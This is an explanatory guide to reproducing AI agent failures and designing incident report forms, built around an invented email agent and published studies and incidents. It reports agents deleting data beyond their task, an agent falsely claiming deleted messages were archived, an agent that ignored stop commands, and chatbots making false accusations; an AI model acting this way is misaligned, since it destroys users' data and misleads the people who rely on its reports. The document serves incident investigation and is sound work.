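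To reproduce a failure, an engineer first has to restore the model version, system prompt, settings and memory that the user had, as far as the report preserves them. A list of what the company changed around the date of the failure helps, including experiments and changes that seemed routine. If the old model or prompt is no longer available, the engineer should record that, because a clean run on the new version is weak evidence about how the old one behaved.

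Next, the engineer feeds in the recorded session up to just before the failure and lets the model continue from there. This preserves the history and takes much less time than repeating a two-hour session. The temperature should match the user's. Setting it to zero makes the runs more alike but can hide failures that depend on the model sampling an unlikely token.

One continuation is not enough, so the engineer repeats the step many times and counts the failures. This gives the reproduction rate, the share of runs under stated conditions in which the failure recurs. Suppose the email agent, given the trace up to the first deletion, calls the delete tool in 12 of 100 runs. The engineer then changes one condition at a time, with another 100 runs for each change. Without the system prompt's line about storage limits, the agent deletes in 2 runs. With that line back and the memory note about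 newsletters removed, it deletes in 11. The storage line is probably the main cause, though the two remaining deletions suggest that it may not be the only one. If the engineer had removed the line and the note together, the result would not have shown which one mattered. Separating several faults behind a single complaint takes more work but uses the same kind of comparison.

Detecting a small difference in failure rates takes many runs. Distinguishing a 10% rate from a 5% rate takes about 430 runs under each condition, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

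### How many runs are enough

Let *p* be the probability that the failure occurs in any one run, and suppose the runs are independent. The probability that a run is clean is 1 − *p*, and the probability that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once, that figure must be no more than 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − *p*) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality, and the smallest sufficient number of runs is

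*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up.

| Failure rate per run | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| 16% | 18 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 0.8% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small rates, 3 divided by *p* is close enough. The rows for 16% and 0.8% match the 2025 routing error at its worst and at its start. The numbers of attempts in those rows are minimums, because a misrouted request did not always produce a visibly bad answer.

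The formula does not hold for the routing error, because sticky routing means that runs within one conversation are not independent. If an engineer's conversation had started on a healthy server, all 373 messages would probably have gone to healthy servers. Repeated runs should therefore start new sessions and, where the fault might be in the serving software, cover different servers and times of day.

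The same equation shows that a few clean runs prove little. After ten clean runs, the highest failure rate compatible with the results at the 95% level is 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. After a hundred, it is about 3%. A report marked "could not reproduce" should therefore state the number of runs and the conditions. Otherwise, a tracker gives the same label to no failures in 10 runs and no failures in 3,000 runs, which are very different findings.

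A rate based on a few failures is also uncertain. Three failures in 100 runs give an estimate of 3%, but the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.6% and 8.5%.

The formula also applies to checking a correction. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs, a single rerun will be clean nine times out of ten even if nobody has changed anything, so 29 clean runs would be a reasonable minimum. *Repair or Resample?* warns that when developers run the whole task again and it succeeds, they may have repaired the fault or merely drawn a different outcome. The paper recommends keeping the history before the failure unchanged, making a limited change and checking whether the mechanism behind the failure is gone.

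Reproducing a failure that occurs in 0.1% of runs can take nearly 3,000 runs. If each run is a long agent session, this may cost more than reproducing a minor failure is worth, but it may be a small expense when the failure could cost someone their savings.

### When the action cannot safely be repeated

Nobody should rerun the request on the email user's mailbox or ask the user to try it again. The same goes for agents that issue refunds, place trades or send messages. Engineers can still repeat the agent's decision without carrying out the action by replacing the delete tool with a stand-in that records the call and returns the result from the trace. If the agent tries to delete a message it was supposed to archive, the failure has recurred and the run can stop.

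*Chronicle* turns this into a method called cut-point replay. The engineer chooses which steps to rerun, and the software supplies the recorded results for the others. It also checks that the new run calls each replaced step the expected number of times. In a benchmark of six recorded failures, a full replay repeated each one identically 20 times without calling the model. Tests made with cut points flagged every failure while the safeguard was missing and accepted the corrected code. The benchmark is small, and a full replay cannot give a reproduction rate because the model does not run again. Measuring that rate requires rerunning the model's decision.

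Recorded results cover only the steps the agent took in the original run. If it opens a message during the replay that it did not open then, the trace has no result to return. The engineer then needs a test account containing a copy of the mailbox or invented messages that resemble it. The account must be isolated from outside systems so that the agent cannot email a real person.

A stand-in also hides any fault in the tool it replaces. If the agent called the archive tool correctly but the tool moved the messages to the bin, every replay of the agent's decisions would look fine. The engineer has to test the real archive tool separately, on a test account with messages that nobody needs.

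## What a report should contain

Software should fill in whatever the product already has on record and ask the user only for what those records lack. Every field should inform a later decision, because one that doesn't wastes the reporter's time and may collect private data unnecessarily.

Existing forms differ widely in length. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve systems for reporting flaws in AI. OpenAI's form for security researchers has four required fields, the US cybersecurity agency CISA requires up to 20, and a form run by the research organisation MITRE has 53 fields in all. Developers told the team that they want to know the model, its version, the user's location and whether the user reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. Asking for the other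 three would not help the user of an email service, who probably doesn't know which model the service runs on.

### The fields

The table assumes that someone files the report from inside the product, so that software can fill in the first nine rows.

| Field | Who supplies it | Decision it serves | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session and message identifiers | Software | Which record to open | Staff search by account and time, and may not find the session |
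| Time of the failure and of the report, with time zone | Software, or the person if the damage came to light later | Which release and which deadlines apply | Nobody can match the failure to a change in the product |
| Product version, model version, access channel | Software | What to run the replay on | A clean replay may only mean that the engineer used another version |
| System prompt version | Software | Whether to examine the standing instructions | Engineers may blame the model for obeying the deployer |
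| Settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort | Software | How to configure the replay | The replay may have a different failure rate |
| Tools called, in order, with versions, inputs and results | Software | Whether to examine the agent's choice or the tool | The agent's own summary is the only account of what it did |
| Permissions and approval steps | Software | Whether to narrow the agent's access at once | Staff may correct the model and leave a dangerous permission in place |
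| Memory in use | Software | Whether an earlier session played a part | The request works on a fresh account and staff close the report |
| Experiment group | Software | Which variant of the product to test | Reporter and engineer compare different products |
| What the person wanted | Person | Whether this is a failure at all | An unwanted deletion looks like a successful one |
| What happened | Person | Which part of the trace to read first | Staff may find a different error and correct that |
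| Why it is wrong | Person | What a correct result would be | Engineers cannot tell when they have corrected the fault |
| Who was or could be harmed, and how | Person | How severe the case is | Staff see 312 deleted messages, all apparently alike |
| Whether the harm continues and anyone can undo it | Person, with software checking where it can | How soon to act | Staff investigate while the bin empties |
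| Whether it happened before | Person | Which earlier sessions to compare | A recurring failure looks like a single accident |
| How to reach the person | Software or person | Whether staff can ask questions or offer help | Staff can neither fill gaps nor return the lost contract |
| Suspected cause (optional) | Person | Where to look first | Usually little |
| Consent | Person | Who may read the attachment, for how long and for what use | Staff do not know whether they may open it |

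Software should record the state of the product at the time of the failure. If a user reports on Thursday what an agent did on Monday, a form that attaches Thursday's version and settings may lead the engineer to investigate the wrong release.

A session identifier helps only while the session's record exists. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) separates what an incident report contains from the fuller data a developer should retain, so a report can be short if the logs behind it are good. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) recommends logging inputs, outputs, model versions and configuration, and keeping a dated record of every model update and every change to safeguards or tool access. With these logs, staff can look up most of the software rows from an identifier and a time. A company that deletes its logs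 after 30 days should copy the relevant part into the report when the user sends it.

Tool calls need the most detail. According to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, an incident can start with a tool that malfunctions, or with an agent that picks the wrong tool, gives it the wrong arguments or calls tools in the wrong order. In the email case, the recorded calls would show whether the agent used the delete tool, the archive tool or a general "move" tool with the bin as the destination.

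Ezell and colleagues would also include the tool's version and its instructions for use as they were that day, because an agent relies on them to know what a tool does. The developer should also keep whatever the tool sent back. Even then the record will have gaps. For example, if an agent operates a web browser, the recorded screens may not show that the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session.

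Permissions and memory are easy to leave out of a report because the conversation may not mention them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents from two public repositories. In one, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, using an access token that had been issued for managing web domains but also permitted deletion. In another, ChatGPT addressed people by first names it had inferred from earlier sessions, including people who had switched memory off. The memory field should therefore contain the notes the product actually loaded, because a report that recorded only the setting would have shown memory as off.

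The same study found that neither repository records how autonomously an agent was running, how many actions it took between the last human input and the harm, whether an approval step existed, whether anyone could undo the result, or who was harmed. For a company's own reports, software can supply the first three from the trace. For example, it can record that the email agent took 313 actions after the user's only message and never asked for confirmation.

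### What to ask the person

The form should ask users what they wanted. The trace already contains what they typed, but a request like "clean up my newsletters" may not match what they wanted.

People can also describe events that are missing from the trace. In a case from Wang and colleagues that closely resembles the email example, an alignment director at Meta watched an OpenClaw agent start deleting the messages in her inbox. She repeatedly sent it commands to stop from her phone, but they had no effect, and by the time she reached her computer and ended the process, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails. If such commands never arrive, the agent's record might show an uninterrupted series of deletions, with no sign that anyone tried to stop them. The person's account would tell the developer that the stop commands also failed, which is arguably worse than the deletions.

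Sidhu and colleagues propose separate dates for when an incident started, when someone detected it and when it ended, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. They point out that "end date" on the European Commission's template could mean the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. A user can answer "Is this still causing you a problem?" more reliably than they can give an end date. The start date can show how much time is left to reverse the harm. If the bin empties 30 days after a deletion, a user who notices on day 26 has four days left to undo it.

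Allowing "I don't know" also makes the other answers more trustworthy. Without that option, someone who doesn't know the answer to a required question will guess, and staff cannot tell the guess from knowledge. Security researchers who tried early versions of FLARE-AI, the reporting form Longpre's team built, complained that it lacked "unknown" options, and the team revised it.

Asking users about earlier occurrences can connect sessions that software stores separately. Dai and colleagues distinguish reports about one exchange from reports about a longer series, such as two weeks of a chatbot telling someone they are a "chosen one". Such a series may contain no message that looks alarming on its own.

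### Observations, guesses and the model's own account

Suppose the email user writes, "It deleted my contract and then lied to cover it up." The user observed the deletion and the false statement that the newsletters were archived. The cover-up is a guess about motive, since the agent may have described the task it was given without checking the result. A form can separate observations from guesses by asking first what the person saw, then providing an optional box for what they think caused it.

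A user's guess about the cause of a failure is worth including, but the report should also describe what the user observed. Laurenzo's counts of file reads and failed checks in Claude Code held up better than her explanation of them.

Many people will also ask the agent why it acted as it did and paste its answer into the report. That answer is weak evidence of the cause, because the model writes it afterwards from the text in its context, which may include the conversation and a log of its actions. The model does not normally have a record of the computations that led to the deletion, and it cannot detect a misrouted request or a compiler bug on the server. The wording of the question can also affect the answer, since a model that tends to agree with its users may accept whatever explanation the user suggests.

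Published examples show how little an engineer can learn from an AI system's confession. According to Wang and colleagues, Replit's coding agent wrote "I deleted the entire database without permission" after it deleted a company's database in 2025. The statement is correct but doesn't explain the cause. The agent that used the domain-management token wrote that it had "violated every principle I was given", which sounds like a full admission but omits the token's excessive permissions. When a journalist asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot to explain its earlier errors, it made further false accusations against him.

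An engineer can treat an agent's explanation of its own action as a hypothesis and test it. The email agent might say that it deleted the messages because a memory note recorded a preference for deletion. This is plausible because the note exists, but removing the note made almost no difference in the replays.

A *Bug report* template for OpenClaw tells the agent to draft the text for the user, but to base every answer on observed evidence. A report drafted this way should also mark which sentences the agent wrote, so that staff do not mistake the agent's account for the user's.

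### What published schemas require

Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, set out 29 reporting criteria for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. They began with 88 criteria from four sources: a scheme for classifying AI systems, the AI Incident Database, a portal for product recalls and the OECD's own monitor of news reports. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three sources and added 19 to fill gaps.

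In the AI Incident Database, by contrast, a "report" is a published document, such as a news article, that editors attach to an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists the fields of the submission form, which begins with the document's web address. The user who lost a contract would therefore need a public account of the loss before submitting a report.

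| | OECD framework | AI Incident Database | FLARE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject of a submission | An incident or hazard | A published document about an incident or issue | Any flaw, whether or not it has caused harm |
| Fields in all | 29 | 19, by Longpre and colleagues' count | Up to 30 |
| Mandatory fields | Seven: title, description, the AI system's relation to the incident, submitter, supporting material, severity, type of harm | Seven, by the same count; the form's main fields are the document's address, title, authors, dates and text, its type, and the incident's date and number | Six: reporter, system, type of flaw, description, type of impact, time |
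| Product version | Optional | No separate field in the editors' guide | Recorded with the system |
| Steps to reproduce | Optional | None in the editors' guide | Optional |

The OECD does not require a submission to have separate entries for the product's name, its version or the date of the failure. AIAAIC, an independent repository of AI incidents, also does not require the system's name. Its public form, *Report an AI, algorithmic or automation incident or controversy*, requires submitters to give the organisation responsible, the impact, the issue and links to coverage.

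These choices make sense for public statistics. A government that wants to know whether AI causes more financial than physical harm needs the type of harm, its severity, the people affected, the country and the industry. It has little use for the system prompt version, which an engineer needs when looking for a fault in a delete tool. The user's industry will seldom help the engineer find that fault. The description, time, product and harm are useful to both. None of the OECD's four sources was a bug tracker, which may explain why steps to reproduce, the item software developers valued most, is an optional criterion near the bottom of the list.

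Some reports are statistically useful even though they contain almost no technical detail. Dai and colleagues discuss a proposed reporting system for a bank's lending algorithm in which each report contains only a claim of possible discrimination and the applicant's demographic details. Many such reports together might show that the algorithm treats one group worse, though an engineer could not learn the cause from any of them.

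A company should keep one record and export from it, so that nobody has to report twice. Staff can add the industry, the type of harm and other public categories later, or derive them from the user's own words. Staff should also answer the OECD's compulsory question about how the system relates to the incident, because the email user cannot choose sensibly among options such as "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "human error" before anyone has read the trace.

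### Consent, redaction and retention

The attached session is usually the most useful part of a report and also the most intrusive. In the email case it could contain the senders, subjects and full text of 312 messages, written by people who never used the agent and won't know a report exists. The contract alone might include two people's home addresses, signatures and bank details.

The form should show the attachment before the user sends it, because users can't tell from a box labelled "include diagnostic data" what they would be sharing. It should also list fetched documents separately from the chat so that the user can remove them one at a time. When the failure involves a mailbox, Gemini's default of sending content from connected apps provides much better evidence than Claude's default of leaving it out, but it also exposes many more people's information.

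The consent notice should say who will read the report. If the email company plans to pass it to the developer of the underlying model, the user should know before agreeing. Sidhu and colleagues recommend restricting access by role and keeping a tamper-evident log of who opened each record. Longpre and colleagues designed FLARE-AI so that developers can receive full technical details while incident databases receive only public information.

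The notice should also state how long the company keeps the attachment. Anthropic keeps rated chats for up to five years, and many people will forget clicking the thumb well before a limit that long expires. Sidhu and colleagues write that retention rules must balance investigation against data protection, but give no period. One reasonable rule would be to delete the raw trace a few months after closing the case, so that it is still available if the failure recurs in that time. Any regression test built from the report should use invented messages, because otherwise the user's mail will stay in the test suite indefinitely.

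Permission to train on the report should be a separate choice, switched off by default. A company could train on reports, as OpenAI has done with ratings. Someone who files a report to get a contract back has not agreed to let the company train on the contract. The company can delete a stored report, but it cannot easily remove the report's influence from a model already trained on it. The report should also record which version of the notice the person accepted, because terms change.

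Redaction reduces exposure but can destroy the evidence. Suppose the contract came from a letting agency that also sends a monthly newsletter, and the agent selected messages by sender. If software replaces every address with "[removed]", the engineer can't see why the agent selected the contract along with the newsletters. Giving each address its own label, such as "Sender 14", would show that they share a sender. But this protects people less, because someone may still recognise them from the remaining details. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from data that organisations had pseudonymised or aggregated.

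Redaction also changes the model's input, so a replay from the redacted trace is a different experiment. Engineers can measure the difference if they still have the original. If the agent deletes messages in 12 of 100 runs with the original and in none with the redacted copy, the redaction probably removed something that contributed to the deletions. A practical arrangement is to give most staff the redacted copy and keep the original for a short period, with access only for the few people who run replays.

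A report should never contain passwords or access keys, even if it is locked. The OpenClaw template includes an instruction for the agent to mask them automatically, along with any email addresses and phone numbers the report does not need. Anyone who has already sent a password should change it.

Reports that a model produced images of child sexual abuse should have no attachments, because possessing or submitting such images may be illegal, even as evidence. FLARE-AI has a question about such material on its first page, and answering "yes" stops the normal submission and directs the person to the appropriate authorities. Most of the twelve systems that Longpre's team surveyed gave no such guidance.

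### Reporters without an account or a transcript

Dai and colleagues say the people who might report include users' friends and relatives, and patients whose doctors use an AI system. Others may encounter only the effects of somebody else's agent. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed another member from a gym's waiting list while testing the booking system. It could not restore the member's place, and the member had no connection to the agent or its user.

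A form that requires a login or a session identifier shuts these people out. The form should accept whatever information they have and mark the software rows as "not available", so that staff do not mistake the missing data for a technical error. A person who received an insulting email from an agent can forward the original message, whose technical headers include a time and a message identifier. The email company may be able to use these to find the session that sent it. The gym member could give the time when the place disappeared.

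A form for someone whom a model has described falsely needs other fields: the exact words, where and when the person saw them, the question that produced them if known, and what is untrue. Staff can then ask the model about the person repeatedly, and should not close the case after one good answer. In another of Wang and colleagues' incidents, Microsoft Copilot falsely presented a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on. The removal lasted only three days, and the outputs kept changing daily.

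Reports from relatives are harder to handle. A mother who reports that a chatbot is encouraging her adult son's delusions may have seen only a few screenshots, while the full conversation is in his account. Her report alone should not allow staff to open the conversation or require them to confirm that he has an account, because a controlling partner could file the same report to spy on someone. She can still describe what she saw, when it began, and whether he is in danger now. A credible danger to life needs a separate emergency procedure, with rules the company has set in advance.

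Some people will want to stay anonymous, but only three of the twelve systems in Longpre and colleagues' survey allow it. The software company ServiceNow, in the documentation for its anonymous *Report an AI case form*, tells reporters to leave out names, email addresses and phone numbers. This protects reporters, but staff cannot ask them questions. A random case number that reporters can use to check for messages would allow some contact without revealing who they are.

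### The email report, before and after

All the details in the table are invented. The user asked the agent to archive old newsletters on Monday, October 5, and noticed the loss on Thursday. The original report was five words long. In the completed version, software filled in the technical rows and the user answered the questions briefly.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | None | Session 7F3A, messages 1 and 2 |
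| Time | None | Failure: October 5, 14:02 UTC. Report: October 8, 08:40 UTC |
| Versions and channel | "your AI" | Mail 8.2 on the web, with the exact identifier of the rented model |
| System prompt | None | Version 41, in use since October 1 |
| Settings | None | Temperature 1.0, medium reasoning effort |
| Tools | None | One search, which returned 312 messages; then 312 calls to the delete tool, all successful; no call to the archive tool |
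| Permissions and approvals | None | Agent may read, move and delete; no confirmation step; 313 actions since the last human input |
| Memory | None | One note, from August: "Prefers newsletters deleted after reading" |
| Experiment group | None | None active |
| What the person wanted | None | "Get old newsletters out of my inbox but keep them" |
| What happened | "deleted my emails" | "It said 'Done, your newsletters are archived.' The archive is empty and a signed contract is gone too" |
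| Why it is wrong | None | "I said archive. And the contract isn't a newsletter" |
| Who was or could be harmed | None | "Me. I have to show the contract to my landlord tomorrow morning" |
| Continuing, and reversible? | None | User: "Yes, still missing." Software: all 312 messages are in the bin until November 4 |
| Happened before? | None | "Don't know. I've only used it twice" |
| Contact | None | Reply to the account's address |
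| Suspected cause | None | "Maybe it thinks archive means delete?" |
| Consent | None | Email company's support staff and engineers may read the session, senders and subject lines, but no message text, for 90 days; a redacted copy may go to the model's developer; no training |

Support staff can restore the messages that morning without knowing why the agent deleted them. The engineers can rule out a fault in the archive tool, since the agent never called it. That leaves them to test the model's choice of tool, the system prompt and the August note.

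The completed report also shows a second fault, which the user did not mention and the original five words did not cover. The contract was among the 312 search results before the agent deleted anything. If the agent had archived them all as requested, the contract would still have disappeared from the inbox, so correcting only the deletion would leave this fault in place.

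## Designing the form so that people fill it in well

Even with software filling in the technical rows, the form for the deleted emails still needs about nine answers from the user. A single page with nine boxes would probably put off all but the most patient users. The designer has to decide what to ask first and what can wait until the company has stored at least a brief report.

### Where the button sits and when it appears

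Employees of one gym could reach the feedback form in their staff app only by opening the list of frequently asked questions and tapping a picture of a light bulb. About 20 active users sent a total of two reports in over a year, according to *FeedAIde* (Ebrahimi Pourasad, Saghiri and Maalej, 2026). Employees also reported some problems in person, so the hidden button may not fully explain the low number of reports. The researchers' replacement opened when the user shook the phone, but several of the seven employees who tried it wanted something more noticeable.

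In a chatbot, the obvious place for the report button is under each answer, so that the software can link the report to that message. This works less well for an agent, because the damage it does often appears somewhere else. The email user noticed the loss on Thursday, in the archive folder, three days after the agent answered "Done". The service therefore needs a second button wherever the agent's actions are visible, such as beside each deleted message in the bin. This button should open the session in which the agent deleted the message. More buttons will bring more trivial reports, but it is better for staff to discard those than to miss reports of real failures.

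The product can also prompt users for feedback. A prompt straight after a task reaches people while they remember it and still have the relevant screen open. One gym employee liked that "reporting starts where I am". But the email user would have had nothing to report at that point, and people who see a prompt after every task soon learn to dismiss it. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how users can report harmful output from image generators, leaves the best moment for such prompts as an open problem.

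It probably makes sense to prompt users for a report when they do something that suggests trouble, such as stopping the agent, restoring a message from the bin or repeating a request in different words. Users may also restore messages for ordinary reasons, so the prompt should be small and easy to ignore.

### How much to ask before the first submission

Some evidence favours longer forms. Studies of issue templates, the preset questions that many open-source projects use, link them to faster repairs. *BRQGen* (Sungur, Köşüş and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which projects with templates resolved issues in about 103 days, compared with 381 days for projects without them. In another study, the median resolution time fell from 68 to 54 days after projects introduced templates. However, well-run projects may be more likely to adopt templates, which could explain part of the difference.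 The figures also cover only the reports that people finished, and reporters in one survey complained that many issues did not fit the prescribed format.

None of these figures measures how many people give up at each extra question, which is what a designer would most like to know. As a hypothetical example, if 5% of the remaining people left at each required question, a form with three questions would lose 14% of the people who started it, and a form with ten would lose 40%. A company can measure its own rate by recording where people abandon the form.

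Asking questions after a report is filed loses people too. Maintainers of Home Assistant, a home automation program, marked 2,742 issues as needing more information, and maintainers of the Brave browser marked 809. The people who filed them seem to have replied to about two-thirds of these requests. When they didn't reply, the maintainers still had the original report, whereas someone who abandons a long form usually leaves nothing.

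The first screen should ask "What went wrong?" and "Is this still causing you a problem?", show what will be attached to the report, and have a send button. The remaining questions can follow on the next screen, after the company has stored the report. Some people who would have answered five required questions will stop after two, which is acceptable when the report includes a trace. The form may need one more required question, about when and where the failure happened, for people with no session to attach, such as someone who received an insulting email from another person's agent.

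### Free text, categories and wording

Fixed categories are quick to select and easy to count, but users have to fit the failure into somebody else's list. FeedAIde, the tool in the gym study, tried to avoid this by having a language model suggest three things the user might want to report, based on a screenshot and a log of recent actions. The suggestions matched the user's intention about 30% of the time, and people were delighted when they did. Otherwise, users could write their own description, though a person in a hurry may well pick the nearest suggestion.

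People also infer from a list what the company expects to hear. In early trials for WeAudit, one participant worried that a list of harms would make people feel "shoved into a certain category". The form should therefore start with an open question, and staff can assign most categories afterwards. Users should still make the choices that change what happens next, such as whether someone is in danger.

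Small changes in wording can remove jargon or a suggested answer:

| Instead of | Ask | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Describe the bug" | "What happened?" | People may not think of an insulting answer as a bug |
| "Did the AI ignore your instructions?" | "What did you want it to do?" | The first version suggests a cause |
| "Rate the severity from 1 to 5" | "What has this led to, or what could it lead to?" | One person's 4 may be another's 2 |
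| "List the steps to reproduce" | "What were you doing just before?", and only if there is no trace | The trace contains the steps, and nobody should repeat a deletion |

Some staff will still want a severity scale to help them set priorities, as three practitioners who reviewed the WeAudit reports did. The form could include an optional scale after the open question, provided that nobody treats the ratings as measurements.

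### The WeAudit study

The WeAudit team began by watching 11 people, aged 18 to 80, look for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, an image generator that ten of them had never used or seen an equivalent of. All 11 struggled to explain which part of an image was harmful and why, even when they sensed that something was wrong. One noticed that the pictures of "poor people" all showed the same style of dress but could not say why this was a problem. Four asked what information the researchers would find useful. Newcomers to AI reporting may need more guidance than the experienced bug reporters at Mozilla and Eclipse, who mostly knew what developers wanted.

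The team also interviewed seven practitioners who already involved users in testing AI products. The practitioners wanted a report to explain what the person had observed, why it was harmful and to whom.

WeAudit's form follows that order. It first asks people to describe what they saw, then asks, "Why do you think this could be harmful, and to whom?" Finally, it asks what a corrected output would look like. Practitioners did not necessarily expect to build the suggested fix, but the answer often made clear what the person objected to. The email user's "get old newsletters out of my inbox but keep them" makes the objection clear in the same way.

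Reporters can add tags for the type of harm and the group affected, and tick a box if the report concerns their own identity or people they know. One practitioner thought the boxes would help a team weigh reports without collecting detailed demographic data. The site also lets users compare the images from two prompts side by side, review their earlier prompts, read worked examples and see which topics other people have reported.

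Forty-five students at a US university tried the system in two classroom sessions. After a ten-minute introduction, they had 40 minutes to look for harmful output, and they wrote 164 reports. Of these, 74% compared the outputs of different prompts. One student saw nothing wrong with the images of "Pakistani people" until they appeared beside those of "Indian people", which were of much better quality. The students spent about 83% of their auditing time on the comparison page, so the page presumably encouraged such reports. Still, AI practitioners had complained in the 2023 interviews that users did not always try small changes to a query, and the page addresses that complaint. A chatbot's form could offer to rerun a request with one word changed, unless the request would make an agent act.

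In a survey afterwards, 31 of the 45 students said the form's structure had helped them put the harm into words. No group used a plain text box for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

The worked examples had a mixed effect. Students who opened more of them filed more reports per prompt tried (*r* = 0.769), though motivated students may simply have done more of everything. Several said the examples helped them get started, which was evidently hard, since the first report took over 12 minutes on average. But many of the students who opened the most examples submitted close variations of them. One student saw an example that contrasted "professional hairstyles" with "unprofessional hairstyles", then reported on professional and unprofessional "head-shots". Such copies raise the reporting rate but reveal little that is new. The topics were also narrow, with race and gender making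 up 69% of the tags for affected groups. An example on a reporting form should therefore show how much detail to give, using a failure unlike the ones the company hopes to discover.

The team then paid 84 crowd workers to check the reports. On average, about 80% of the checkers said they could understand why the reporter found the output harmful. When agreement was low, it was usually because the report was unclearly written. In a few cases the researchers understood the harm but most checkers did not, possibly because few checkers belonged to the same group as the reporter.

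Dozens of reports remained hard to interpret. Deng and colleagues suspect this was because the form never asked about a concrete use for the images. One student found the question "to whom" hard to answer without knowing where an image would appear. People who report a failure from their own work already have a use in mind, so asking what they were trying to do should help.

Ten practitioners, three of them from the first round of interviews, reviewed the results and found that the reports helped them understand the harms. But they said open answers would be hard to analyse in large numbers. In the three weeks after the sessions, 17 students posted 62 comments on each other's reports. Seven of the nine most frequent commenters had written only one or two reports, which suggests that some people would rather add to an existing report than start one.

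The study is a better guide to wording than to how many people will use a form. The students were in a classroom, had been told to look for harm, and did not need the pictures for anything. Someone whose contract has just disappeared is unlikely to spend 12 minutes on a first report. The practitioners had not tried the system at work and were only imagining how they would use it there.

### Follow-up questions

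A follow-up question can target the one detail missing from a particular report, which a fixed form cannot do. It also works best when asked early. At Home Assistant, the median reply took 31 minutes when maintainers asked for more information within an hour, and almost ten hours when they waited more than four. At Brave, the medians were about 1.5 hours and 13.5 hours. Sungur and colleagues also found that unanswered requests had generally come later. Maintainers may have been quicker to question people who were already active in the discussion, so asking early may not account for the whole difference.

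*BRQGen* tests whether a language model can ask these questions as soon as a report arrives. Sungur's team gave three models 427 incomplete reports, on which maintainers had asked 1,073 questions. The models' questions covered 35% to 52% of the maintainers' questions. Nearly all of this coverage came from the first round, in which the best model covered 514 questions. It covered 42 more in all later rounds. Another language model supplied the reporters' answers, so the test does not show how long a real person would tolerate the questioning.

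The models were poor at detecting when a report needed no more questions. Of 429 reports that had apparently needed no clarification, the three models classified 72, 39 and 1 as complete. Counting only the gaps that the models had rated as highly severe raised this to between about half and two-thirds of the complete reports, while the models still flagged at least 80% of the incomplete ones. A sensible form would ask one or two optional questions in a single round, and only about gaps that prevent staff from acting.

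FeedAIde always asks two questions. The seven gym employees each reported the same four problems and feature requests with both FeedAIde and the old text box, and all preferred FeedAIde. They rated its helpfulness at 3.4 out of 4, against 1.1 for the text box. Two experts, one of them an author of the paper, scored the steps to reproduce at 2 out of 2, against 0.14 for the old form. However, those steps came from the automatic log of what the user had done, so the questions contributed little to that score. Each request to the model took 10 to 20 seconds, and every participant said a faster system would be easier to use.

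The experts also noticed that the questions about feature requests often refined the user's proposed solution when they should have explored the problem. A model's questions about the email report might likewise cover whether the user wants a confirmation step before deletions, and miss the contract.

### Tools that comment on a draft

Some tools review a draft report and suggest improvements before it goes to the developer. An early one was CUEZILLA, which Bettenburg and colleagues built alongside their survey. Developers rated 289 bug reports, and the team used the ratings to train models that classified reports as bad, neutral or good based on features such as code samples, screenshots, numbered lists and readability. CUEZILLA could then suggest changes, such as adding a screenshot, and show facts drawn from the project's history, such as that easy-to-read reports get fixed sooner.

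The best model for each project agreed with the developers on 43% to 50% of reports, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three classes of equal size. This is too inaccurate for a quality score shown to users, because many would receive undeserved criticism. The suggestions might help even without a reliable score, but the team had not yet tested them on users.

*Toward Interactive Bug Reporting for (Android App) End-Users* (Song, Chaparro and colleagues, 2022) describes BURT, a chatbot for reporting bugs in Android apps. BURT asks users what went wrong, what should have happened and which steps led to the problem. It checks each answer by trying to match it to a screen in a map of the app, and it offers pictures of likely next steps. The researchers built each map beforehand by exploring the app automatically and recording people as they used it.

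Eighteen people reported bugs through a chatbot called BURT, and 18 others reported the same bugs through a form with separate boxes. Each group produced 54 reports. The BURT reports had fewer wrong steps (8%, against 20% with the form) and left out fewer of the necessary steps (19%, against 32%). But 16 of the BURT reports described the failure itself incorrectly, compared with 8 from the form. In most of those 16, the person had started with something vague, such as "the app crashed", and did not improve it when BURT asked them to rephrase. BURT also asked people to rephrase their steps 176 times, and only about a third of these requests followed an identifiable mistake by the user. Such requests would annoy people who are already angry with the chatbot they are reporting.

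Newer tools look for gaps in a report. *Studying and Automating Issue Resolution for Software Quality* (2025) describes AstroBR, which points out unclear steps and suggests missing ones. On 21 reports from five Android apps, its score for finding missing steps was 71% higher than an older tool's. *Can We Enhance Bug Report Quality Using LLMs?* (2025) uses language models to arrange loose text under standard headings and, before submission, show the reporter what is missing. These models can run on the company's own machines, which would be a considerable privacy advantage when the draft quotes someone's mail.

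An AI agent has no fixed set of screens to map, but the form could use the trace of its actions to show the email user a short list of steps in plain language: searched for newsletters and found 312 messages, deleted 312 messages, reported that they were archived. The user could then tap the step that was wrong. This should take less effort than describing it and would give the engineer an exact place to start.

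### When the assistant writes the report

A tool that writes the report for the user saves the most effort but also carries the most risk. Sungur and colleagues cite a test in which a language model improved bug reports without consulting the people who wrote them, and the rate of wrong information rose from 2.9% to 13.7%.

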